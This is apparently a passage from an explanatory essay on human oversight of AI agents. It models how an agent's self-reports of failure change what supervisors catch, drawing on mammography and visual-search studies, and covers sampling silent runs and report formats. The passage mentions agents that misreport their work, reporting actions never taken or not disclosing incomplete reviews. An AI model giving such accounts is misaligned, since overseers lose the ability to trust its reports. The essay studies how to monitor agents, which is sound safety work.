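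The experiments differ from agent work in ways that could matter. Jones and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade, using false information if necessary, and they varied how often it was right but not whether it admitted doubt. Each discussion lasted about a minute. A student also can't test an answer to a physics question the way a developer can test code by running it. The experiments most closely resemble cases where a developer accepts code without testing it, perhaps because it uses a library they don't know.

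Supervisors of real agents are somewhere between the two conditions, because they discover some failures and miss others. The agent that fails in 18.4% of its silent runs would probably fail in three or four of 20 such runs. If only one in ten of its failures is ever discovered, a supervisor who accepts all 20 runs has a 69% chance of discovering none. That supervisor could easily decide that the agent no longer needs checking. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described doing this: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

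### How developers decide what to read

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had found ways to avoid reading everything. Some judged the agent's plan instead of its code. They worked out the plan with the agent beforehand and, if it looked good, assumed the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but it can't reveal a step that the agent planned and then skipped. In the logging job described at the start, a plan that lists all 15 files would look perfect even if the agent then skipped some of them.

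Others compared the agent's explanation with its summary of changes. One developer looked over both and was satisfied if the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This check can catch an agent whose actions don't match its explanation, but not one that has misunderstood the task.

Developers also relied on test results because they are quicker to read than code. Several said relying on them was only as good as the tests. One thought nobody would have to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product needed. The 71 silent defects were cases where the tests did not capture everything the product needed.

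Some developers trusted the agent most in areas they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." On record, his review would count as a full inspection, but it's unclear what errors he could have caught. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but it is weaker if both agents tend to misread the same requirement.

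Checking also takes more than one reading. The developers found an agent's code harder to follow than their own, and whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review the whole change again because the agent might have altered something else. This gives them a reason not to look too closely at a report of no problems.

The interviewees described these habits in 2025, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews can show that some developers approve work they haven't read, but not what share of agents' work is approved unread. Measuring that would require comparing approvals with records of what each reviewer opened, ideally over months, to see whether the share grows as people get used to an agent.

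Some people say they relax after a run of good results, while others say they become more careful after bad ones. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, and one who had found an agent changing things outside the task now always looks at the exact changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". When the failure was an agent misrepresenting its work, users tended to propose checking by hand. But people who had experienced a given kind of failure considered it less serious, and were more willing to keep delegating, than people who had only imagined it.

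The same survey suggests that people learn little from experience about silent failures in particular. Each person judged five of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice, including an agent reporting actions it never took. People reported having experienced the easily noticed kinds more often, perhaps partly because they had encountered the other kinds without knowing it.

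### Approval steps and disclaimers

One response is to require a person's approval before the work continues. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a tool for systematic literature reviews, in which researchers gather and assess the studies on a question by a fixed method. AI agents draft the research questions and search terms, analyse the papers and write a report. The user must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and validate the final report.

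Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers, used the tool for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Nineteen chose 1 or 2, and 22 chose 3. The other 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5, so they seemed ready to accept the output unchecked, even though the tool was designed around checking.

People might act differently in practice. None of the 63 had completed a full review with the tool. Some who trusted it might read the report carefully if their names were going on it, and some sceptics might click "approve" when a deadline was close, so a required approval doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the report. Islam and colleagues also found that people who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust its unchecked output more, although the correlation was modest (0.30). That makes sense, since having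 to check everything would remove much of the expected saving.

Another common safeguard is a disclaimer that the AI may be wrong, but this seems to make some people trust the AI more. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer. In written comments, some took the disclaimer on AI information as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

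This evidence is weak. It comes from a few comments, and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because when there was no disclaimer, people still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for a banner at the top of the page.

The reaction is still plausible. If an agent ends every report with "I may have missed something", the sentence gives no information about any particular report. But a supervisor who reads it as candour may conclude that the agent would have mentioned a real problem, and so trust the rest of the report more.

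## When self-reporting makes oversight worse

An agent's self-report can flag a failure that the supervisor would have missed, but a report with no flags can lead the supervisor to check less and miss a failure they would have found. If the second effect is larger, the supervisor would find more failures without self-reports. This can happen even when a report with no flags is evidence that the work succeeded.

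### The break-even recall

Suppose an agent fails 100 times, and its supervisor finds 60 of the failures without self-reports, a catch rate (h0) of 60%. The agent then starts writing self-reports. The supervisor deals with every failure the agent flags but checks less carefully when the agent reports no problems, and finds only 40% of the failures in those runs (h1).

If the agent flags 20 of its 100 failures, the supervisor learns of those 20 and finds 32 of the other 80. That makes 52, which is eight fewer than before. If the agent flags 50, the supervisor finds 20 of the other 50, and the total rises to 70. In general:

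share of failures detected = r + (1−r)h1

Self-reporting helps only if this share is greater than h0, which means that

r > (h0−h1) / (1−h1)

If the supervisor's catch rate on silent runs fell from 60% to 40%, the break-even recall would be 0.20/0.60, meaning the agent would have to flag 33.3% of its failures to make up for the drop. If the catch rate fell only to 55%, flagging 11.1% would be enough. If the supervisor stopped checking silent runs altogether, the agent would have to flag 60% of its failures to match what the supervisor caught before.

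The agents in the file reviews had a recall of 19.6%, which would fall short of the 33.3% break-even. Using the catch rates from Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, the break-even is 36.9%, or 41.3% after allowing for the correct warnings that students overrode.

### When the agent flags the easy failures

The failures that an agent leaves unflagged may be harder to find, so a lower catch rate on silent runs doesn't prove that the supervisor has relaxed. Suppose the agent flags half of the failures, and the supervisor would catch 80% of those and 40% of the rest. The catch rate is then 60% overall and 40% on silent runs, even if the supervisor checks as carefully as ever.

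To separate the two effects, let *a* be the share of the agent's flagged failures that the supervisor would have caught without the flag. Let *b* be the share of unflagged failures that the supervisor would catch with no self-report, and b' the share they catch after reading a silent one. Without self-reports, the supervisor detects ra + (1−r)b of all failures. With them, the supervisor detects r + (1−r)b'. The difference is

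net change = r(1−a) − (1−r)(b−b')

The first term is the gain from flagged failures that the supervisor would have missed. The second is the loss from silent failures that the supervisor would have found. The two are equal when recall is

(b−b') / [(1−a) + (b−b')]

If a is 80%, b is 40% and b' is 25%, the break-even recall is 0.15/0.35, or 42.9%. This table shows what happens to 100 failures when recall is below or above that level.

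| | Recall 30% | Recall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Found without self-reports | 52 | 68 |
| Gained from flags | +6 | +14 |
| Lost after silence | −10.5 | −4.5 |
| Found with self-reports | 47.5 | 77.5 |

At 30% recall, the agent flags 30 failures, but the supervisor would have found 24 of them anyway. Reading 30 correct flags could easily convince the supervisor that the reports are useful, because the reports don't show which failures the supervisor would have found without them. The supervisor also doesn't see the 10.5 extra misses, because they are silent failures.

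### Shared blind spots

An agent and its supervisor often rely on the same evidence. Both can see a crash, but a missing function call may leave no sign for either to notice. If both use the same tests, a gap in the tests hides the same failure from both. The agent can also misread an ambiguous request without the supervisor realising that the request had a second meaning.

Training may add to the overlap. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correct more often. If evaluators penalise the failures they notice, training will tend to remove those failures and leave the ones that people overlook. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether this causes agents to overclaim. They found that more capable models were no more likely to disclose an incomplete review, so improving models may not by itself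 raise recall.

Software and the people who use it can miss the same problems. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a British trial in which 50 trained readers examined mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The software's errors were strongly correlated with the readers' errors, and it tended to miss the cancers that readers missed without help.

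The overlap is only partial. In a study of chest X-rays, *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, the software found 42 of 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of 20 obscure ones. Twelve of the 13 lesions it missed were found by at least one human reader. That is encouraging for a hospital with several readers per image, but a single supervisor won't find everything a group would.

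When the agent and the supervisor share blind spots, flags help less, because the agent mostly flags failures the supervisor would have found anyway. Checking less when the agent reports no problems also does less harm, because the supervisor would have missed most of the unflagged failures anyway. The following three agents each flag half of their failures, and the supervisor would find 60% of each agent's failures without self-reports. In each case, the supervisor checks less when the agent flags nothing, and so catches half as many of the unflagged failures as they would have without self-reports.

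| The agent mostly flags failures that the supervisor finds | a | b | b' | Found with self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 30% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Neither easy nor hard | 60% | 60% | 30% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 30% | 90% | 45% | 72.5% |

These agents have the same recall, but the first makes oversight slightly worse and the third makes it much better. The most valuable flags are about things that only the agent is likely to know, such as a guess it made halfway through a long run.

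Whether self-reports help also depends on the supervisor's skill. Suppose an agent flags half of its failures, and supervisors catch every failure it flags. Without self-reports, a beginner would catch 50% of the failures the agent would have flagged and 10% of the others, while an expert would catch 95% and 60%. With self-reports, the catch rate for unflagged failures falls to 5% for the beginner and 40% for the expert. The beginner's total rises from 30% to 52.5%, but the expert's falls from 77.5% to 70%. Self-reports would help the expert only if the agent flagged more than 80% of its failures, while the beginner would benefit if it flagged more than 9.1%.

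In the mammogram data, Alberdi and colleagues found that the less sensitive readers, who normally caught fewer cancers, did better with the software on easy cases, while the most sensitive readers did worse with it on difficult ones. The average effect across all 50 readers was not significant, so an average can hide a decline in performance among the people who are best at checking.

### Catch rates with and without marked cancers

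A follow-up study, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), gives figures for all three catch rates. The researchers chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others examined them without. This table shows how often the readers correctly recalled the patient for more tests.

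| What the software did | Readers without its marks | Readers with its marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The first and last rows correspond to a flagged failure and a silent one, so a is 90%, b is 46% and b' is 21%. If the readers had acted on every correct mark, the break-even recall would have been 0.25/0.35, or 71%. But they recalled only 81% of the marked cancers, while the other group recalled 90% without marks, so on these figures no recall would have been high enough. The drop from 90% to 81% could be due to chance, but a flag still helps only if the supervisor acts on it.

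These numbers are rough. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group using the software included 12 radiologists, compared with six in the other. Only nine cancers had no marks at all, and four of those were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding the probably invisible cases, the catch rate on unmarked cancers was 54% without the software and 33% with it, which is still a large difference. Alberdi and colleagues also describe a study by Taplin's group in which the same 19 radiologists read 341 sets of mammograms with and without the software. With it, they caught more of the visible cancers it marked but, like the readers in the follow-up, fewer of those it didn't.

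The readers in the follow-up had already used the software in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. Nobody told them it would miss two thirds this time. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting. The readers seem to have relied on the software as if it still missed only about 30%. A supervisor who learns to trust an agent on routine work and then gives it something harder could make the same mistake.

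### Why higher recall may not be enough

Higher recall (r) would always help if b' stayed the same, because the agent would flag more failures and leave fewer silent ones for the supervisor to miss. But as silent failures become rarer, the supervisor may check less, which would lower b'.

In this example, a and b stay at 80% and 40%.

| Recall | Catch rate after silence (b') | Found without self-reports | Found with self-reports | Change |
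|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 52% | 54.5% | +2.5 points |
| 50% | 15% | 60% | 57.5% | −2.5 points |
| 70% | 5% | 68% | 71.5% | +3.5 points |
| 90% | 0% | 76% | 90.0% | +14.0 points |

The agent with 30% recall improves oversight a little because its supervisor still checks almost as carefully as before. At 50% recall, the supervisor checks so much less carefully that the gain becomes a loss. If b' had fallen below 9% at 50% recall, the supervisor would have detected fewer failures in total than with the 30% agent.

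If the supervisor acts on the flags, self-reporting improves oversight once recall exceeds b / [(1−a) + b], which is 66.7% here, even if the supervisor no longer checks any silent runs. A better agent would probably also begin to flag harder failures, which would make its flags more useful than assumed in the table.

It is uncertain how far checking falls in practice. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes work by Wolfe and others showing that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that many attempted remedies fail. Someone who opens every file may therefore still get worse at spotting a bad one. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it.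 If those models are right, a careful supervisor should check less when fewer silent runs fail, and the time saved may be worth the missed failures.

One experiment points the other way. Zheng and colleagues, whose work Alberdi and colleagues summarise, had seven radiologists read mammograms with different sets of marks. When the marks covered fewer cancers and included more false alarms, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. A poor aid may distract people as well as fail to warn them, so b' need not rise just because an agent becomes less reliable. Because recall and false alarms changed together, it is hard to isolate the effect of recall.

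### Whether an imperfect channel is worth having

People who favour self-reports can argue that every problem an agent correctly reports is a gain. Even if the agent admits only a few of its failures, the supervisor knows more than before and can keep checking for the others. OpenAI similarly describes confessions as one of several safeguards, used to bring misbehaviour to light.

The formula supports this argument when b' equals b, because the second term disappears and the net change is r(1−a), which can't be negative. The argument is also strong when the supervisor wasn't going to check anything. In that case a, b and b' are all zero, and an agent with 20% recall raises detection from zero to 20%. Many developers approve work they haven't read, and even a poor reporting channel is an improvement for them.

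Critics reply that supervisors won't keep checking. The mammogram readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's marks, yet those who had the marks caught fewer of the unmarked cancers than those who didn't. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader may look carefully and notice something ambiguous, then dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. Or the reader may be more willing to let a doubtful case pass on the first look, knowing that the software will offer a second opinion. That reader could follow the procedure exactly and never change a decision because a mark was missing, yet still catch fewer cancers.

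The same could happen to a developer reviewing code, who might see an odd line and decide that the agent would have mentioned it if it mattered. Telling the developer to open every file wouldn't help, because they would already have opened the right one.

Some evidence suggests that stronger measures work. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that a mild statement about the aid's weaknesses had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced it. The stronger message also helped when cancers were rarer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants who had to search each image before the software's marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

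A supervisor could copy Kunar's method and check the work before reading the self-report. This should keep b' close to b while preserving the gain from flags. But it removes much of the appeal of self-reports, since the supervisor has to check every run and can't use the report to decide where to look. Knowing that a report is coming might also make the first check less thorough, as Alberdi and colleagues suspect happened with the mammograms.

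The critics would give the agent's account no weight. Smyth and colleagues conclude that an agent's final report doesn't reliably show what it did, and recommend comparing the report with the record of its actions. That is sensible for claims of success, but a supervisor who also ignores the flags needlessly misses r(1−a) of the failures. At 70% recall in the earlier example, that would be 14 failures in every 100.

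A better version of the critics' rule is to act on flags and treat silence as if there were no report. Supporters of self-reports also recommend this, but it requires the steady checking that critics doubt supervisors can manage. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the size of b−b'. Even a weak reporting channel is worth having if silence barely affects checking. But if silence greatly reduces checking, an agent with low recall does more harm than good, unless the supervisor would have caught few of the silent failures anyway.

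The formula also counts all detected failures as equal, however serious, and ignores the time supervisors spend on false flags. Alberdi and colleagues also summarise a study of more than 200,000 patients at 43 centres, in which radiologists who used the marking software found hardly any more cancers but ordered more follow-up tests and biopsies.

### What remains to be measured

Recall is the only quantity in the formula that researchers have measured for AI agents writing self-reports, and only on particular tasks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. This is some guide to h1 but gives no value for h0, because all the programmers saw the code pass its checks. The mammogram study gives values for all three of a, b and b', but for a different kind of aid and a small set of cancers.

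A general rule about automation reliability can't fill the gap, because reliability counts all correct answers, including silence about successful work. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats a common finding that people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below 70–75%. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's performance. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs, flags a fifth of those failures and never raises a false flag would also be 96% reliable by this measure. But its recall is only 20%, well below either break-even in the examples above.

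A team could measure the missing catch rates on past runs that it knows failed. To estimate a, it would give reviewers flagged failures with the self-reports removed. To estimate b and b', it would give reviewers silent failures, choosing at random whether to include the report, and mix in successful runs so that reviewers don't expect every run to contain a failure. The reviewers would also have to identify the actual fault. In the British mammogram trial, about 13.5% of the correct decisions to recall a cancer patient were based on something in the image that wasn't the cancer.

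A team would need about 150 reviews of silent failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall from 40% to 25%. Few teams will have that many known silent failures, so most will have to decide how much to trust an agent's silence with only a rough idea of how much it changes their own checking.

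## Deciding which silent runs to check

Supervisors can decide beforehand which silent runs to check, even if they don't know how much less carefully they check when an agent reports no problems. The decision then depends on how much work a check takes, how much harm a missed failure would do and how often silent runs fail, regardless of how reassuring a particular report sounds.

### Setting the threshold

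Let *c* be the cost of a check, *d* the chance that it finds a failure if there is one, and *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches. As with the half-hour check earlier, checking is worthwhile if the average saving exceeds the cost. The saving is qdL, where *q* is the residual failure rate, so the condition is

q > c / (dL)

If a check costs $20 and finds 80% of failures, and a missed failure costs $1,000 (L), the threshold is 20/(0.8 × 1,000), or 2.5%. L includes only the extra cost of finding the failure late. If a repair costs $200 today and $1,200 next month, L is $1,000.

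If an agent fails in 30% of its runs and raises false flags in 5% of its successful ones, it needs a recall of at least 94.3% to keep failures to 2.5% of its silent runs, according to the required-recall formula. If its recall is lower, silence is not a good enough reason to skip the check. The required recall depends heavily on the stakes.

| Loss from a missed failure | Check if the residual failure rate is above | Recall needed to skip the check |
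|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 26.1% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 94.3% |
| $10,000 | 0.25% | 99.4% |

If this agent flags half of its failures, 18.4% of its silent runs are failures. The supervisor should then accept silent runs on the $100 jobs and check them on the $1,000 jobs, even if the reports look identical.

The 80% may be too high, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent defects. With d at 39%, the threshold rises to 5.1%. The check is then worth less, but the work is no safer, so a better check might be worth buying. Cheap checks can be worthwhile even when the risk is low. An extra automated test that costs $2 and finds 20% of failures is worth running whenever more than 1% of silent runs fail.

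### Measuring the residual failure rate

Published recall figures vary too much to show which side of the threshold a given agent is on, so the supervisor can find out by checking a random sample of that agent's silent runs.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and flags 100 of them. The supervisor checks every flagged run and finds that 90 failed. The supervisor then checks 90 of the 900 silent runs, picked by a random number generator, and finds that 9 failed. That 10% failure rate suggests that about 90 of all 900 silent runs failed. The agent therefore flagged 90 of roughly 180 failures, a recall of about 50%.

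Because the estimate rests on only nine failures, the 95% confidence interval for the residual failure rate is wide, from about 5% to 18%, or 45 to 162 silent failures. Recall could therefore be between 36% and 67%. The other 810 silent runs are still worth checking, because even a 5% failure rate is twice the threshold. Checking them would cost $16,200. If 81 of them failed and the checks found 80% of those failures, it would save about $65,000.

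The calculation also assumes that the checks on the sample found every failure. If they found only 80%, the sample had an estimated 11 failures instead of 9, so the estimated residual failure rate rises to 12.5% and the estimated recall falls to 44%.

Each check has to look at the real state of the work. In the logging job, that means opening all 15 files, or triggering an event in each and seeing whether an entry appears in the log. For a changed flight booking, it means looking up the booking.

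### How many clean checks are enough

A supervisor who finds no failures in the sample still can't conclude that no silent runs failed. If a share *q* of silent runs failed, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1−*q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the residual failure rate. After 120 clean checks the bound is 3/120, or 2.5%, which just meets the threshold in the example.

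That again assumes perfect checks. If each check finds a failure only 80% of the time, the bound is 3/(0.8n), and the supervisor needs 150 clean checks. Finding a failure doesn't disqualify the agent, but the supervisor then needs a larger sample.

| Failures found in the sample | Checks needed to support 2.5%, if checks find every failure | If checks find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 150 |
| 1 | 190 | 238 |
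| 2 | 252 | 315 |
| 3 | 311 | 388 |

The supervisor should choose one row before starting. Planning 150 checks and then extending the sample to 238 after finding a failure gives a bad agent a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of accepting it above 5%.

The clean-sample test often rejects reliable agents. An agent whose silent runs fail only 1% of the time, well below the threshold, has just a 30% chance of getting through 150 such checks without a detected failure. A supervisor who can check more runs would do better to use a larger sample and allow two or three failures. Anyone who expects only 200 silent runs might as well check them all, since a sample of 150 saves just 50 checks.

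Sampling also can't justify skipping checks when a single failure would be very expensive. If a missed failure costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.025%, and showing that the failure rate is below it would take 15,000 clean checks. For work like that, the supervisor should check every run.

### Where to check more often

A supervisor usually knows something about a run before reading its report, and can use that to decide which runs to check further. The loss from a missed failure is high when the work is expensive or can't be undone. The supervisor should check irreversible work, such as deleting records or sending payments, before it takes effect. On unfamiliar work, the agent may fail more often and flag less of what goes wrong.

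Developers seem to want agents to check in selectively. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers who use coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to choose when to ask the developer for approval. A small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar actions. Low-risk actions go ahead and appear only in the session summary, while the riskiest ones wait for the developer. In a test with 11 changes and a simulated cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four changes needed approval.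 Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which was given the developer's preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four.

This was a demonstration with invented approval histories, and Hedwig asked a simulated permissive developer about four changes when, according to the judge, it didn't need to ask about any. A more basic problem is that if a developer unknowingly approves silent failures, the system will learn from those approvals to ask less often about that kind of work. Hedwig also counts failed tests, but work with a silent defect may pass its tests.

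Some checks should therefore stay random, including some of the runs that look routine. The supervisor also has to calculate the failure rate separately for each group. Suppose 100 of the 900 silent runs are risky and 800 are routine, and 20 runs in each group failed. A supervisor who checks all the risky runs and a random 80 of the routine ones can expect to find 22 failures in 180 checks, or 12.2%, but the rate for all 900 runs is 4.4%. To estimate that rate, the supervisor has to count each failure in the routine sample ten times, because only one in ten routine runs was checked, and then divide the total number of failures by 900.

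After a change of model, prompt or type of task, the supervisor should start again with a new sample, because p or r may have changed since the 150 clean checks. Light random checking will reveal a decline only slowly. If the residual failure rate jumps to 10% and the supervisor checks one silent run in ten, finding 80% of the failures among the runs checked, the first detected failure will come after 125 silent runs on average, by which time the agent will have produced 12 or 13 silent failures.

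### Convenient samples and second-hand checks

Supervisors tend to check the runs that are easiest to check, which can badly skew their estimate of the residual failure rate. Suppose 600 of the 900 silent runs are short, and 12 of those failed, while 78 of the 300 long ones failed. The residual failure rate is 10%. But a supervisor who checks 90 short runs because they take less time will probably find about two failures, conclude that the rate is near 2%, and stop checking. Checking only the runs that look suspicious is likely to make the estimate too high.

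Reading the report again, or asking an AI to explain why the work is right, is a weak way to check a run. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages that a search program picked out, and a third saw only an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

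| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated from the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

The people who read explanations were as confident as the others. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly lower, because they accepted nearly all of the correct answers. A supervisor who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. If a check catches only 40% of failures, supporting a 2.5% threshold takes 300 clean checks instead of 150.

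The participants were members of the public. Irons and colleagues told them that a *different* AI would check each answer, which may have made the explanations more convincing than an agent's defence of its own work. Still, the passages show that checking against the source doesn't always require reading all of it.

### Reviewers who miss rare faults

Even a reviewer who looks at the work itself may miss a failure because failures are rare. If 2.5% of silent runs fail, the reviewer sees 39 good runs for every bad one.

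In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in displays somewhat like an X-ray of a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect may be overestimated, since smaller studies reported bigger effects, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying results.

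One objection is that people in these experiments answer too fast. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 people searched for tools, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the misses seem to have been slips that people noticed a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff add that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so such slips probably explain few of the mistakes radiologists make. Developers take even longer to read a code change.

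Radiologists, too, miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared mammogram readers' performance on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Slow, expert reading doesn't seem to remove the effect of rarity.

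How rare each kind of target is also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches. The players had 78 illegal items to look for, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who often sees crashed commands could be poorly prepared to notice the rare run in which the agent quietly skipped part of the request.

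These experiments all involved searching pictures, so they can't show how much the effect would reduce d in code review. But a supervisor shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on mostly failed runs will hold when failures are rare. If d is 50% instead of 80%, then 150 clean checks only support an upper limit of 4% on the residual failure rate.

### Inserting known faults

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

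Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the picture learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score is too low has to take more training.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested whether a burst of threats improves professional screeners' performance. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They did better on that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

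The known targets can also be scattered among ordinary searches instead of coming in a burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) did this with searches for letters. In their last experiment, with 81 people, this raised detection of rare targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement didn't depend on telling people how they had done on the inserted targets, so it seems to have come mainly from making targets feel more common.

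The gain was modest and narrow. In another of their experiments, people looked for either a T or an O. When every inserted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other. This may be because, as eye tracking showed, people looked first at items that resembled the letter inserted most often but did not look at more items overall. This suggests that inserting crashes into agents' work would do little to help a reviewer notice omissions.

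Evidence from real airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, but the performance data are classified. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that unrealistic inserted images can do harm by giving the searcher one more kind of thing to look for. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

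A team could do the same with agents' work. It might take a good version of the logging change, remove the call from one file, and put the run into the reviewer's sample with its silent report unchanged. The inserted runs should resemble silent failures the team has found, and the team should tell reviewers which ones they missed. It also has to keep the altered work out of the product and exclude the inserted runs from the residual failure rate.

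Telling reviewers the result of every check could make them miss more problems. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people got feedback after each search, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

The team can also use inserted faults to estimate d under realistic conditions. The threshold and the sample size both depend on d. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 inserted faults, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If d were 58%, the supervisor would need 207 clean checks to support the 2.5% threshold. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of fault the team thought to insert, and a reviewer who finds most of those may still miss other kinds.

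## Report formats that make silence easier to interpret

Besides checking more silent runs, a supervisor can change what the agent must report. In the logging job, the developer asked only for a summary, so a lack of flags could have several causes. A different report format would have made it possible to tell some of them apart before anyone opened a file.

| Format | What silence means | What it costs | How it fails |
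|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions only: "tell me about any problems" | The agent found nothing, didn't look or couldn't report | Almost nothing | All three look alike |
| An answer for every item: done, not done or not checked | A blank row is a missing answer, and a row marked "done" is a claim | Longer reports and more false flags | The agent writes "done" without looking |
| Each claim linked to a log entry or test | A claim with no link has no support yet | Record-keeping, and someone to judge the links | The evidence is real but doesn't prove the claim |
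| A separate report on shortfalls after the work | The agent named nothing when asked directly | A second request for every run | The agent can't list what it never noticed |
| A regular signal that the channel works | Silence counts only while the signal keeps coming | Very little | The signal carries no information about the work |

### Confirmation letters in auditing

Financial auditors can check what customers owe a company by writing to them, and detailed rules cover whether to ask for a reply in every case or only when there is a disagreement. *AS 2310* (2023), the standard for audits of public companies set by the US regulator, the PCAOB, defines both kinds of request. A negative confirmation request states the balance and asks the customer to reply only if they disagree, while a positive request asks for a reply either way.

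Suppose an auditor writes to 100 customers and 10 of the balances are wrong. Forty customers, including four with a wrong balance, open the letter and check the balance. The other 60 throw the letter away. If the letter asks for a reply only when the balance is wrong (a negative request), the auditor gets four objections and 96 non-replies, and six of those 96 balances (6.3%) are wrong. If it asks for a reply either way (a positive request), the auditor gets four objections, 36 agreements and 60 non-replies. The 36 agreed balances are all correct, while six of the 60 with no reply (10%) are wrong, the same rate as among all 100.

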